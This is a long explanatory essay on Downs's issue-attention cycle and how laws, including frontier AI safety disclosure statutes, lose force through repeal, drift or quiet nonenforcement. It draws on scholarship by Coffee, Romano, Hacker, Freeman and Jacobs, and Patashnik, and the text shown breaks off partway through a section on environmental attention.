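# The issue-attention cycle and quiet nonenforcement of technology laws

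## The issue-attention cycle and what it means for a law to fade

The issue-attention cycle is a model of public opinion that the American economist Anthony Downs proposed in 1972 to explain why public concern about a problem rises steeply, stays high briefly and then falls, often while the problem remains. The model is also relevant to laws that governments pass when concern is near its peak, because someone must fund and carry out those laws after the public has moved on.

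A law might require the developers of the most powerful AI models to publish plans for keeping those models safe. In the first year, the developers publish their plans, reporters read them, and an official in the attorney general's office compares each one with the statute. Ten years later the statute is still in the code, but one developer has published nothing for three years and another posts the same page every January with the date changed. The official left long ago and nobody replaced her. The law has faded because people stopped checking compliance, even though no legislature repealed it and no court struck it down. Estimating how likely today's AI laws are to end this way, rather than through repeal or a federal law that overrides a state's, requires Downs's account of why public attention declines and a way to recognise a faded law, which is harder than it sounds.

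### Downs's five stages

Downs (1972) took the environment as his main example in *Up and Down with Ecology*. The article came out soon after the first Earth Day, when American worry about pollution was rising fast (Gupta, 2015). Downs noticed that attitudes to the environment had changed much faster than the environment itself, and he concluded that public alarm does not simply track how bad things are. It goes through five stages that vary in length but nearly always come in the same order.

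In the pre-problem stage, the harm exists and some experts or interest groups worry about it, but the public does not. American cities, for example, had smog long before the first Earth Day. Conditions are usually worse at this stage than after the public takes notice, a pattern Downs also saw in racism, poverty and malnutrition.

The next stage is what Downs called alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. A dramatic series of events, or something less obvious, suddenly makes the public aware of the problem, and people become both alarmed and confident that society can solve it fairly soon. Downs attributed this confidence to an American habit of treating obstacles as external to society, so that enough effort can solve a problem without fundamental social change. Politicians feel strong pressure to agree. This is a natural time to pass laws and found agencies, and in ecology's case it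 produced both the Environmental Protection Agency and a much stronger Clean Air Act in 1970.

In the third stage, people realise that solving the problem would take a great deal of money and require large groups to give something up, because part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit them. Downs's example is cars, which cause congestion and much of the smog but also give mobility to the millions of people who keep buying them. Sometimes a technical fix can remove the harm and keep the benefit. Downs thought that Americans tend at first to expect such a fix for almost every problem, and that they are usually wrong about the most pressing social problems.

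The third stage shifts almost imperceptibly into the fourth, a gradual decline of interest. Some people get discouraged, others feel threatened by the subject and avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. Meanwhile, a newer problem has usually reached the stage of alarmed discovery and draws attention away. The old issue then enters the post-problem stage, a long period of low attention in which interest occasionally returns.

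Polls from the years after the article fit this pattern for ecology, with one complication. Resources' *Environment an enduring concern*, a review of surveys up to 1977, reports that the share of Americans who named pollution or ecology as a top national problem dropped sharply after 1970. By 1977 most people volunteered the cost of living and unemployment instead, and the environment had not had prominent news coverage since 1972, apart from the occasional oil spill. Yet when pollsters asked about the environment directly, they found that concern was strong and even growing. So salience (how much people attend to an issue at a given time) can collapse while opinion on the issue holds steady. This matters for a law's survival because a vote on repeal asks the public about the issue directly again, and people may well answer as they did before, whereas an enforcer can let cases sit without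 asking the public at all.

### Which problems go through the cycle, and what stays behind

Downs thought only some problems go through this cycle, generally those that have three features to some degree. First, most people suffer from the problem much less than a minority does, which may number in the millions but is usually under 15 per cent of the population. Second, the suffering comes from social arrangements that bring real benefits to a majority or a powerful minority. Downs's example is the rule that kept fuel-tax revenue out of public transport, to the short-run advantage of car owners and the highway lobby. Third, the problem is not intrinsically exciting, or is no longer so. The public thought about the causes of city riots while television showed them every night, but much less once the riots or the coverage stopped.

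Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post that reprints this part of the article, adds an exception. Economic conditions are a perennial answer to Gallup's long-running question about the country's most important problem, while other concerns come and go. One would expect this exception from the first condition, since the economy affects nearly everyone.

AI looks like a candidate for the cycle, though an imperfect one. It easily meets the condition about benefits, since a great many people use the products and a few very large companies sell them. The condition that only a minority suffers fits less well. People who have lost work or money to AI are a minority, but the catastrophes that safety laws address could reach everybody. Until one happens, though, it hurts nobody, so public attention may fade much as it does when only a minority suffers. AI is exciting at the moment,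 but Downs's condition allows for problems that lose their excitement. A single large accident could change the course of public attention to AI.

Downs wrote that in the last stage of the cycle, the institutions, programmes and policies that governments may have created while interest was high "almost always persist and often have some impact" after attention has moved elsewhere. He cited the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the federal government set up early in the War on Poverty. By 1972 poverty had faded as a central issue, but the office still existed, and many of its programmes had had significant success with far less money than it would have taken to reduce poverty decisively. Downs also held that a problem that has been through the cycle almost always gets more attention and public effort, on average, than one the public has yet to discover.

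Congress replaced the office in this example with a successor agency in the mid-1970s and abolished that agency in 1981, but Head Start, the preschool programme that began under the office, outlasted both by decades. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, by the political scientists Peters and Hogwood (1985), has terms for these outcomes. A government organisation founded at the peak of attention may carry on with the same task (maintenance), disappear without replacement (termination), or give way to a new body with a similar task (succession). Peters and Hogwood also found more organisational activity after a peak than before it in federal records from 1933 to 1982, which is some support for Downs.

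Peters and Hogwood point out that Downs left open whether the public discovers the cost before or after the government acts. If the public discovers it before, enthusiasm may fade before any law is passed. If the public discovers it afterwards, its interest has already produced programmes and agencies, which do not dissolve by themselves when people grow tired of the subject. AI safety laws that have already been passed fall into the second case, so Downs's claim about lasting institutions applies to them.

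But an institution can persist while one of its duties lapses. An attorney general's office will certainly exist in ten years, and by then it may have dropped this statute in favour of forty others. Downs's own favourable example was one of persistence with some effect and too little money. His model therefore gives a reason to expect laws to survive the loss of attention, but it leaves open how much enforcement will survive with them.

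### Eight ways for a law to lose force

The imagined case above ends in quiet nonenforcement, which is one of several possible outcomes for a law. These outcomes differ in who acts and whether the act leaves a trace, but people often group them together by saying that a law "went nowhere".

| Way | What happens | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | A legislature removes the law or its main duties | A recorded vote |
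| Weakening amendment | A legislature keeps the law but narrows its duties, its penalties or the group of firms it covers | A recorded vote |
| Preemption | A higher level of government overrides the law, whose text may stay in the code without effect | The higher government's own law, or a ruling that applies it |
| Court invalidation | A court holds the law void or bars officials from applying it | A judgment |
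| Sunset | The law reaches its end date and nobody renews it | A date in the original text |
| Loss of funding | A legislature cuts off or withholds the money for enforcement | A budget |
| Announced nonenforcement | A government states openly that it will not enforce a law that remains in force | A public statement |
| Quiet nonenforcement | Officials leave violations alone, and nobody announces a decision to stop | Usually nowhere |

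The last row makes frequencies hard to compare. Repeals leave a record that researchers can count, but counting faded laws means looking for things that did not happen. A list of known endings will therefore tend to overstate repeal and understate neglect.

The rows also overlap. If a legislature strikes out the budget line for an enforcement unit, that is loss of funding, and it can be dated to the vote. If the budget stays flat for eight years while prices rise and the legislature gives the same unit six new statutes to enforce, nobody has decided to cut enforcement, and the result is much closer to quiet nonenforcement. One kind of ending can also follow another. A legislature may repeal a statute that officials gave up on ten years earlier, and a count of repeals would then record an active political defeat even though the law had ended through neglect. It is sensible to classify a law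 by what was happening when it stopped affecting anyone's conduct.

### A test for a faded law

Since quiet nonenforcement leaves no document of its own, one has to infer it. Three kinds of evidence are worth looking for:

1. Documented violations without action. An auditor, a journalist or a court file shows that firms broke the law, the enforcer had the information and the power to act, and after a reasonable time it has done nothing.
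2. Falling staff or budget. The people and money assigned to the law shrink, after allowing for inflation and for other duties that the same people have taken on.
3. Required reports that never appear. The law obliges the enforcer to publish something, say an annual summary of incidents, and the summary stops coming or never came.

Each of these signs alone can have an innocent explanation. An enforcer may pass over documented violations because they are trivial or because it is working on worse ones. A unit may shrink because its early work on rules and forms is finished. A report may be late for reasons unrelated to enforcement. The inference that a law has faded becomes strong when documented violations coincide for years with a shrinking office or missing reports. Without documented violations, it stays weak regardless of the budget.

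Under the doctrine of desuetude, a statute can become void through disuse. Justice Neely, writing for West Virginia's highest court in a 1992 lawyer-discipline case, said this may happen to a penal statute if it forbids something that is wrong only because the law forbids it, people have violated it openly and pervasively for a long time, and there has been a conspicuous policy of not enforcing it. On that basis the court held a 1923 provision void so far as it stopped crime victims from seeking restitution instead of prosecution. Like the test above, the court's test considers both violations and what officials did about them. But it requires conspicuous nonenforcement, and quiet nonenforcement is by definition inconspicuous, so a law could fade completely and still fail the court's test.

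A law that fades normally remains in force. In *District of Columbia v. John R. Thompson Co.* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the city could use ordinances from the 1870s, which officials had ignored for generations, to prosecute a restaurant for refusing to serve Black customers. Unlike a repealed law, a dormant law of this kind is still available to later officials who want to enforce it. This can also be a drawback, and Wikipedia's *Unenforced law* notes the criticism that unenforced laws invite selective enforcement.

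The test does not use the number of cases an enforcer has brought, usually the first figure people look at, because a low number may mean that nobody is looking for violations or, equally, that firms comply, perhaps because they expect someone to look. An enforcer whose threats everyone believes might never have to bring a case.

The number of cases is even less informative when a law covers few firms. Suppose a law covers ten developers, and each has a 5 per cent chance of breaking it in any year, independently of the others. An enforcer that caught and prosecuted every violation would still go three years without a case about 21 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of thirty, for ten developers over three years). If the enforcer detects half the violations and acts on half of those, the figure rises to about 69 per cent. An enforcer that has stopped enforcing the law will certainly bring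 no cases. Three years without a case therefore favour the explanation that enforcement has stopped over perfect enforcement by roughly five to one, but over partial enforcement by only about one and a half to one. The 5 per cent is invented, and outsiders do not know the real rate, which is why the test begins with violations documented independently of the enforcer.

A law must also have had some force before it can fade. Wikipedia notes that legislatures pass some laws as symbols, with little or no intention of enforcing them. Other laws are never enforced because the money for the first hire never arrives. These may be worse failures than fading, but Downs's mechanism does not explain them, because a loss of attention cannot reduce enforcement that did not exist when attention was high. Calling a law faded therefore requires evidence of some early activity, such as inquiries, warning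 letters, staff in post or a first round of published reports. A law without any belongs under "never enforced", unless it is new and its enforcer is still hiring, in which case it belongs under neither heading for now.

Most of the laws at issue here are still close to that position. They include California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI law in Illinois, and the duties that the European Union's AI Act places on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Their enforcers and enforcement powers differ, but each law aims to make developers disclose or manage the risks of their most advanced systems. The oldest dates from 2024, so none has had time to fade under the test, and any forecast has to rely on older laws and on theories about why enforcers lose interest.

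## Theories of why enforcement falls while a law survives, and why it may not

Theories that predict fading enforcement start with the public losing interest in a problem within a few years, as Downs described. The firms that must obey a law think about it every time they file something under it, so they keep lobbying after voters have stopped watching. Nonenforcement is easier for them to obtain than repeal, which takes a public vote. Officials can let budgets and staff shrink without many outsiders noticing, and courts will rarely order them to resume enforcement. Once firms expect no penalty, some stop complying. The argument can fail at any of these steps, and the law professor Roberta Romano and the political scientist Eric Patashnik have given reasons to think that laws hold up better than it implies.

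### Firms that keep lobbying

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often beat large ones in politics. Suppose a disclosure law costs ten firms $300,000 a year each and gives 100 million adults a benefit worth ten cents a year each. The total benefit is $10 million and the total cost is $3 million, so the law is worth having. But nobody will spend an afternoon defending a benefit worth ten cents, whereas each firm can easily justify paying a lobbyist.

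John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, built a theory of financial regulation on this idea. Investors are what Olson called a latent group, too scattered to organise by themselves. Coffee argued in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that they win only after a crisis, when ambitious politicians have a reason to organise on their behalf. As the crisis recedes, the better organised side recovers its advantage. Agencies implement the new law half-heartedly and enforce it weakly, and eventually the legislature trims it. Coffee calls this rise and fall the regulatory sine curve. Because enforcement weakens before the legislature acts, anyone who watches only for repeal will notice the decline late.

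Coffee also called the prevention of systemic risk (the risk that one bank's failure brings down others) a political orphan. Even groups that usually speak for investors may side with the banks on it, because stricter rules can reduce lending. AI safety laws could have a similar problem, since many of the people they protect also want better and cheaper AI products.

His clearest example comes from a later essay, *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018). Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, directed federal regulators to curb bonuses that reward bankers for taking dangerous risks. In 2011 the regulators proposed weak rules that would have let each large bank's board decide which employees below the executive level to cover, but they never adopted them. They circulated a new version in 2016 and did not adopt it either, and the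 Trump administration then shelved the project. In 2018 Section 956 was still in force, but regulators had adopted no rules under it.

Only some of Coffee's evidence concerns neglect. Congress weakened the law by recorded vote when it raised the size at which a bank comes under the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. Section 956 belongs under "never enforced", because nobody ever had to comply with it. Coffee's best evidence of falling enforcement is that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought 15 new actions against public companies in the first half of 2018, 67 per cent fewer than a year earlier. That covers only half a year, and case counts have the problems described above. Coffee therefore gives good reason to believe that organised firms win looser regulation once a crisis has passed, but weaker reason to believe that they do so mainly through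 neglect.

The theory is also too vague about timing to predict much about where a law will be after ten years. Coffee says the securities and banking laws of the 1930s lasted largely untouched for about half a century, while Dodd-Frank had a few years at most. He suggests that the villains of the 1929 crash were more vivid and their conduct matched the reforms better. The European Union reformed and retreated more slowly than the United States, perhaps because no single party can take control of it in one election. Coffee admits that the European retreat might not have started yet.

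### Why neglect is easier to get than repeal

A repeal bill has to pass through committees and floor votes, and each stage gives reporters a reason to write about the subject again. The bill also reminds voters of the issue, and they may not have changed their minds about it. A legislator who wants less enforcement can avoid this attention by doing nothing.

In a 2004 article on the American welfare state, the political scientist Jacob Hacker described policy drift, in which a policy's effects change because the world around it changes while its formal rules stay the same. The federal minimum wage is a common example. Congress sets it in dollars, so its real value falls as prices rise unless Congress raises it. Opponents can therefore reduce its real value by blocking increases, without proposing a cut. Hacker expected drift where political obstacles make a policy hard to replace and the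 people who run it have little freedom to adapt it.

An enforcement budget can drift in the same way. Suppose a unit's budget stays at $2 million a year for ten years while its costs rise by 3 per cent a year. By the end, the budget buys what about $1.5 million bought at the start. If the legislature has also given the unit four more statutes of similar size, each of the five gets the equivalent of about $300,000, which is 85 per cent less than the original law had at the start.

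A technology law can also drift because the technology changes. A duty that fits one decade's products may apply to very little in the next unless someone rewrites it. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) describes how procedural burdens lead agencies to avoid rewriting rules. He sees this as a reason to pass fewer laws aimed at particular technologies, since in his view general rules on fraud and harm usually suffice. A supporter of AI laws could accept his account of the mechanism and conclude that legislatures should make such laws easier to update.

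Murray Edelman, another political scientist, argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that the unorganised public mainly wants reassurance about a threat, and gets it when the government passes a statute and founds an agency. Organised groups care about tangible results, so they keep bargaining over how officials apply the statute. Unlike Downs, who thought people lose interest because the problem turns out to be costly or dull, Edelman thought they stop watching because they believe the government has dealt with it. If Edelman is right, passing a safety law itself speeds up the loss of attention.

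Edelman's argument also raises the possibility that a law never had any force. Legislators have a motive to pass such laws. Romano (2014) observes in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that leaving the details to agencies lets Congress be seen to act during a crisis and blame the agencies if the policy fails. Dodd-Frank required 400 sets of rules, and agencies had missed 104 deadlines by the Act's first anniversary. If legislators know an agency will miss a deadline, the deadline is hard to distinguish from a symbolic promise. Early activity by a law's enforcer would be evidence against Edelman's argument in that case.

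### Shrinking the enforcer

The executive branch can weaken a law without changing its text. In *Structural Deregulation* (2021), the law professors Jody Freeman and Sharon Jacobs distinguish two ways of doing this. Substantive deregulation weakens or withdraws particular rules, usually through public procedures that courts can review. Structural deregulation weakens the agency itself by leaving posts empty, sidelining experts, moving money elsewhere, filling the agency's time with busywork, or attacking its reputation.

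Little in federal law prevents this. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, exempts agency management and personnel from its rulemaking procedures, and courts generally treat the president as outside the Act. Freeman and Jacobs found workarounds in the civil-service and budget statutes too, and concluded that only Congress could stop a determined president. They classify shifts in enforcement priorities as substantive deregulation, the more visible kind. That classification seems doubtful, because an agency can stop pursuing one type of violation as quietly as it can leave a post empty.

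Structural deregulation can also happen openly. In *President Trump's Campaign of 'Structural Deregulation'*, Freeman and Jacobs (2025) applied their theory to the first weeks of the second Trump administration, when Russell Vought took over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, closed its headquarters and ordered all its work to stop. Plaintiffs sued over several of the administration's measures, and judges temporarily blocked some, including the domestic spending freeze. Freeman and Jacobs thought the campaign's speed had probably led to mistakes that exposed it to legal challenge. Plaintiffs have much less to challenge when an office loses one lawyer a year and never replaces them.

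Freeman and Jacobs describe a deliberate process, but enforcement can also fade without anyone intending it. A busy attorney general who has never heard of a disclosure law can leave its enforcement as unstaffed as a hostile one would. The damage may also outlast the neglect. Bednar (2025), in *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*, argues that presidents need capable agencies as well as control over them to make policy. The same should hold for a later official who wants to revive a dormant law. She can order enforcement on her first day, but the agency may have no staff who know how to evaluate a safety plan.

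### Why courts seldom order enforcement

In federal law, the main obstacle to forcing an agency to act is *Heckler v. Chaney*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1985. Death row prisoners in Oklahoma and Texas had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections, arguing that it had never approved the drugs for that purpose. The agency refused, and the prisoners sued. The Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action.

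Justice Rehnquist's opinion gave several reasons why courts should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. The agency has to judge whether someone broke the law, whether it would win, whether the case fits its priorities and whether it has the resources to pursue it, and it can judge these things better than a court can. An agency that declines to act usually doesn't coerce anyone, so people have less need of a court's protection. The decision also resembles a prosecutor's choice not to indict, which courts have long left to the executive.

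Congress can overcome the presumption against review by writing into a statute when the agency must act. The Court also left room for review where an agency openly adopts a general policy so extreme that it abandons its statutory duties. According to Velikonja's *Accountability for Nonenforcement*, courts will leave even large shifts in enforcement alone unless they amount to a categorical programme of nonenforcement for the future. The doctrine therefore protects quiet nonenforcement better than announced nonenforcement, because a challenger can attack an official's statement that she will never enforce a statute but has almost nothing to attack when she lets complaints pile up.

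*Deregulation Through Nonenforcement* (Deacon 2010) argues that an administration that dislikes a rule has an incentive to stop enforcing it rather than repeal it. Repeal requires public notice and comment, invites a lawsuit, and is closely reviewed by courts. Courts hardly review a decision to bring no cases, and the public cannot easily see that such a decision has been made. Deacon drew his examples from the administration of George W. Bush. He proposed relaxing judicial review of rulemaking so that officials would have less reason to avoid rulemaking.

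Velikonja would instead have agencies give reasons for any large increase or decrease in enforcement, so that journalists and Congress could compare those reasons with what the agency does. This might work well for an agency in the news, but it would do much less for a forgotten one, because journalists and Congress are no longer watching it.

State courts do not have to follow *Chaney* when they apply state law, including state AI laws, which state officials enforce, because the case interprets the federal Administrative Procedure Act. The practical difference is limited, though, because courts in California and New York can issue a writ of mandamus, an order to an official to perform a legal duty, only when the duty leaves the official no discretion. In 2018 New York's highest court refused on this ground to order New York City's police to enforce animal-cruelty and health laws against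 the ritual killing of chickens on Brooklyn streets.

Mandamus might still force officials to publish reports. If a statute requires an official to publish a summary by 1 January each year, she has little discretion not to. An outsider who cannot force her to bring a case may therefore be able to force her to produce the missing summary. A private right of action would let others sue the firms directly instead of relying on her to bring a case.

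### A law whose nonenforcement was announced

Unlike quiet nonenforcement, the pause in enforcing the TikTok divestiture law was publicly announced. Congress passed the law in April 2024. It barred American app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless ByteDance, its Chinese owner, sold the app's American business. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before its deadline of 19 January 2025. On 20 January President Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce it for 75 days, and he extended the pause several times that year while his administration arranged a sale.

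The president had a popular reason to suspend the TikTok law, since the app had about 170 million American users. Falling attention played no part. The order was public, and the pause continued even though members of Congress objected. So officials do sometimes ignore a law openly and get away with it. But few voters would miss a safety report, and if an attorney general announced that she would stop asking for them, the main effect would be to remind people that the reports exist.

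If the possible fines are large enough, a company may comply with a law even when the government has told it that it doesn't have to. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their American stores until mid-February, several weeks after the president's order, and restored it after the attorney general had assured them in writing that they would not be liable. The law allowed fines of up to $5,000 per user, which for 170 million users comes to $850 billion. Even a one-in-ten-thousand chance that a later administration would try to collect that sum has an expected cost of $85 million.

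### When a firm stops complying

The arithmetic works differently when fines are small. Suppose a firm complies with a disclosure law if complying costs less than

pF + R,

where p is the chance of a penalty, F is the fine and R is the reputational loss the firm expects if it breaks the law. Let F be $1 million. If an active enforcer makes p equal to 0.5, the expected fine is $500,000. If the enforcer loses most of its staff and p falls to 0.02, the expected fine falls to $20,000.

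R depends on attention as well, because a missing safety plan can embarrass a firm only if someone notices and others care. Say R is $400,000 while the press is interested and $40,000 afterwards. The firm then stands to lose the following amounts:

| | Press interested | Press has moved on |
|---|---|---|
| Active enforcer (p = 0.5) | $900,000 | $540,000 |
| Depleted enforcer (p = 0.02) | $420,000 | $60,000 |

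A firm that can comply for $300,000 will do so in three of the four cases. Either an active enforcer or an interested press is enough to make compliance worthwhile, so the firm stops complying only when enforcement is weak and the press has lost interest. The two are likely to happen together, because attention also protects the enforcer's budget. A law with small fines therefore depends on attention through both R and p.

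Larger fines would help. At p = 0.02, a fine of $25 million would restore the original expected fine of $500,000. With a fine of $100 million, the expected fine alone would be $2 million, and the firm would comply even if no journalist was watching.

Firms do not observe p directly. They have to guess it from years without a case, and their lawyers may keep assuming the worst, so compliance can outlast enforcement by some time. Firms can also comply partially. Coffee expected that the weak pay disclosures regulators had accepted from banks would mostly have produced boilerplate. Similarly, a developer that finds its safety plan a nuisance can republish last year's version for almost nothing, so the plans may well lose substance before any developer stops publishing one.

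The model leaves out some reasons to comply. Many firms obey laws because their lawyers tell them to, without estimating p. The fall in R may also be smaller than daily press coverage suggests. Suppose a developer expects a 1 per cent chance each year of a serious accident, and thinks having no published safety plan would then cost it an extra $100 million in lost business and lawsuits. That adds $1 million a year to R, more than enough to make it comply in every case in the table. This holds only if the developer takes the risk seriously and believes the missing plan would make its position worse.

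### Why a crisis law may be too hard to undo

Romano, who teaches at Yale, agrees with Coffee that Congress passes its major financial laws after crises. He worries that good laws will then erode, but she worries that bad ones will last too long. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) places her among the scholars who criticise such statutes as hasty "bubble laws". In her account, legislators under pressure to do something adopt ready-made proposals before anyone understands what went wrong, and the results are then very hard to correct. She calls this the iron law of financial regulation.

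Romano argues that laws are hard to repeal mainly because the American system has many veto points. Committees, either chamber of Congress or the president can stop a repeal. She points out that it took decades to repeal the Depression-era separation of commercial and investment banking, and eleven years to make fairly small revisions to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. Legislators are also short of time and prefer new problems to ones they have supposedly solved. Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, adds that regulators also prefer to leave things as they are.

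The same paper tests parts of the theory on 25 important banking statutes from 1927 to 2010, ten of which Congress passed during a financial crisis or within two years of its end. One test finds that these ten cluster in time, which is expected because Romano selected them by date. Her regression on all 25 statutes is more informative, and implies that the odds of a major banking law were nearly four times as high during and just after a crisis as in other years. She also finds that crisis laws contain more regulation and that more regulation follows them, although one of the three crises had a much smaller effect than the others. These measures come from the text of laws and rules, so they do not show how much of the regulation was enforced.

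Romano and Coffee disagree about a requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 that auditors check public companies' internal controls. Coffee says officials and legislators quickly cut it back, with the accounting regulator relaxing its standard in 2006 and Congress adding exemptions later. Romano replies that it took eight years and an act of Congress to exempt only the smallest firms, and that Congress pressed the regulators into much of what they did in between. She also disputes his view that the public is defenceless, because unions, public pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers lobby on these issues in normal times too, and business is often divided. But officials relaxed the requirement before Congress did, as Coffee's sequence predicts.

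Romano proposes that crisis laws expire after about five or six years, with an expert review before Congress votes on renewal. Coffee objects that the industry would capture the review. Romano answers that public hearings would attract the press and be harder to capture than an agency's private decisions. If she is right, agencies can weaken a law privately more easily than Congress can change it in public.

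That also limits how far Romano's theory counts against fading. Veto points make repeal difficult, which is one of the conditions under which Hacker expects drift. Opponents who cannot repeal a law have more reason to cut its enforcer's resources. Officials' preference for the status quo could sustain either enforcement or inaction. An office that reviews safety plans every spring will probably continue out of habit through several uneventful years, but the same habit will keep an office idle if it has never opened a file.

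### Laws that firms and agencies build around

Patashnik (2008) offers a better reason to expect a law to keep its force. *Reforms at Risk* follows American reforms in areas such as taxes, farm subsidies and airlines after Congress passed them. The reforms that lasted had broken up the old arrangement of firms, officials and interest groups, and people had invested in the new one.

Airline deregulation, the standard example of a lasting reform, survived partly because the firms most likely to fight for the old rules had disappeared. Kelman (2008) recounts in *How to sustain reforms*, a book review, that deregulation bankrupted the carriers that had gained most from the old rules and brought in new airlines that existed because of the change. Companies also invested in route systems that suited the deregulated market.

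Patashnik was less sure about the federal purchasing reforms of the 1990s. They won over career staff, abolished a forum where losing bidders could protest and attracted new suppliers, but the old interest groups remained. (Kelman led those reforms, so his review is not neutral.) Congress repealed a 1988 Medicare reform after older people objected to paying premiums immediately for benefits they would receive later, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government.

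In *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, Patashnik and Weaver (2020) advise analysts to ask whether a policy will build its own support (self-reinforcing feedback) or its own opposition (self-undermining feedback). A disclosure law for AI developers seems unlikely to be repealed as the 1988 Medicare reform was, because it doesn't charge millions of voters. It is less clear whether the law will build support. Unlike airline deregulation, which abolished a regulator and needed little enforcement afterwards, a disclosure law needs a regulator indefinitely.

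Support could come from people who use the disclosures. Insurers might price policies on them, and large customers might write them into contracts. A missing plan would then cause trouble for someone with money at stake, even if no journalist noticed. The developers' staff who prepare the safety plans would also have an interest in keeping the work going. Compliance also gets cheaper with repetition. If the $300,000 in the earlier example was mostly setup costs, and each later plan costs only $50,000, the firm will keep complying even in the worst case in the table, where it stands to lose $60,000 by not complying.

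Regulated firms may come to like a law. Romano quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, who said that burdensome regulation could act as "a bit of a moat around our business", because it kept competitors out. A law that applies only to the largest AI developers protects them less, since it exempts small rivals. But if one large developer complies and another publishes nothing, the compliant one would have the knowledge and the motive to complain.

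### A disclosure law after ten quiet years

Imagine a law that requires AI developers to publish safety plans, and suppose that no accident has brought it back into the news for ten years. Extended to this case, the theories predict different things:

| Theory | The statute | Enforcement | What developers publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine curve (Coffee) | Probably narrower, after quiet lobbying | Weak for some years before the amendment | Less, and more general |
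| Policy drift (Hacker) | Unchanged and out of date | Too small for its duties | Plans that fit the rules but miss newer risks |
| Symbolic law (Edelman) | Unchanged | Never amounted to much | Reassuring documents from the start |
| Hidden deregulation (Deacon; Freeman and Jacobs) | Unchanged | Falls under unsympathetic officials, and recovers slowly if staff have left | Less, once firms notice |
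| Iron law (Romano) | Unchanged or longer | Whatever was routine early on | Much the same as before |
| Reorganisation (Patashnik) | Secure if others have come to rely on it | Helped by complaints from users and competitors | Useful plans if somebody uses them, boilerplate if nobody does |

Most of the theories predict that the statute will survive the ten years, and only Coffee's clearly predicts that the legislature will have cut it back, so the text of the law is poor evidence of which theory is right. The enforcer's payroll records would be better evidence, especially if they showed whether staff left gradually or soon after a change of administration. It would also help to know whether anyone outside the government had used a safety plan for anything in the previous year.

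## Measurements of public attention and what it leaves behind

Most of these theories begin with the public losing interest, and several depend on what the government built before that happened. Downs based both points on his own observation of American politics. Researchers have since compared his model with decades of polling and with the federal government's records of its reorganisations, which help to show what remains after attention fades. Polls show how much attention AI had by the midterm elections of November 2026, although the results depend heavily on how pollsters ask.

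### Federal organisations as a record of attention

Peters and Hogwood measured the government's own attention to a subject by tracking changes in federal organisations. Founding or abolishing an office usually takes a law or something equivalent, so it requires a decision that can be dated. They rejected budgets as a measure because spending can rise without anyone's interest when more people qualify for a benefit. They went through the *United States Government Manual*, the official handbook of federal bodies, and coded each change between March 1933 and July 1982 as an initiation (a new organisation), a succession or a termination. This gave them 2,071 events in fifteen policy areas and a residual group.

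In almost every area, activity was concentrated in one decade. Defence had 61 per cent of its events in the 1940s, welfare had 40 per cent in the 1960s, and the environment had 67 per cent in the 1970s. Different areas peaked in different decades, as one would expect if problems compete for attention. Natural resources had one peak in the 1930s and a slightly higher one in the 1970s, so a subject can come back after decades of relative quiet.

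Peters and Hogwood's counts of activity before and after each peak support Downs's claim about lasting effects for some subjects but not others. They report that activity in five areas was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it. The environment is not one of the five, because its peak came at the end of the data. Their "1930s" cover less than seven years and their "1970s" twelve and a half, which makes the later period look busier than it was. Per year, welfare activity still roughly doubles, from one event before its peak to two afterwards, and defence and international affairs also rise. But transport, which is among the five, falls from about 2.2 events a year to 1.8, and housing, which is not, falls from 2.3 to 1.5.

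The tables also give a rough count of how often organisations disappeared. They contain 786 initiations and 973 successions, which leaves 312 terminations. The government was about three times as likely to replace an organisation as to abolish it, but it still abolished one for every two and a half it founded. In environmental policy, Downs's own example, there were fifteen initiations and eleven terminations. The Environmental Protection Agency survived, but many smaller bodies evidently did not, so Downs's claim that such organisations "almost always persist" looks too strong.

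Peters and Hogwood measured public concern using 79 Gallup polls from 1935 to 1981 that asked about the country's most important problem. In seven of the twelve areas they could match, organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four it peaked in the decade after. Welfare was the only area where organisational activity peaked first. This is reasonable evidence that governments respond to public attention, but a decade is a coarse unit because all five of Downs's stages could fit inside one.

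A more serious limitation is that the measure cannot detect quiet nonenforcement. An office that stops opening case files but keeps its name and its place in the handbook produces no event, so Peters and Hogwood would count it as maintained. Their data can show that organisations outlast public attention, but not whether they remain active.

### Why some agencies last

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones followed subjects such as nuclear power, pesticides and smoking through decades of press coverage and congressional hearings. They found long stable periods broken by short bursts of change. The effect of public attention depended on its tone. When people were enthusiastic about a subject, the government set up new bodies and left them to specialists. Outsiders then stopped watching, and the arrangement could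 last for decades. Bursts of criticism tended to break up such arrangements.

Their best-known case is civilian nuclear power. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors, and a single friendly congressional committee oversaw it. Critics later took the issue to other committees, the courts and state regulators, and in 1974 Congress split up the commission.

On this account, an agency can do well when the public stops paying attention. It still hears from the people who care about its work, who in the nuclear case mostly wanted more reactors. An office that reviews AI safety plans would probably hear mainly from developers. It might then survive and stay busy while requiring less of them each year, and the law would weaken more slowly than if the office lost its staff.

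### The environment fifty years later

Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015), in *Anthony Downs, "Up and Down with Ecology"*, distinguish opinion on an issue from attention to it, meaning the priority people give it over everything else they might think about. Downs's model concerns attention, and it can now be tested against half a century of public attention to the environment.

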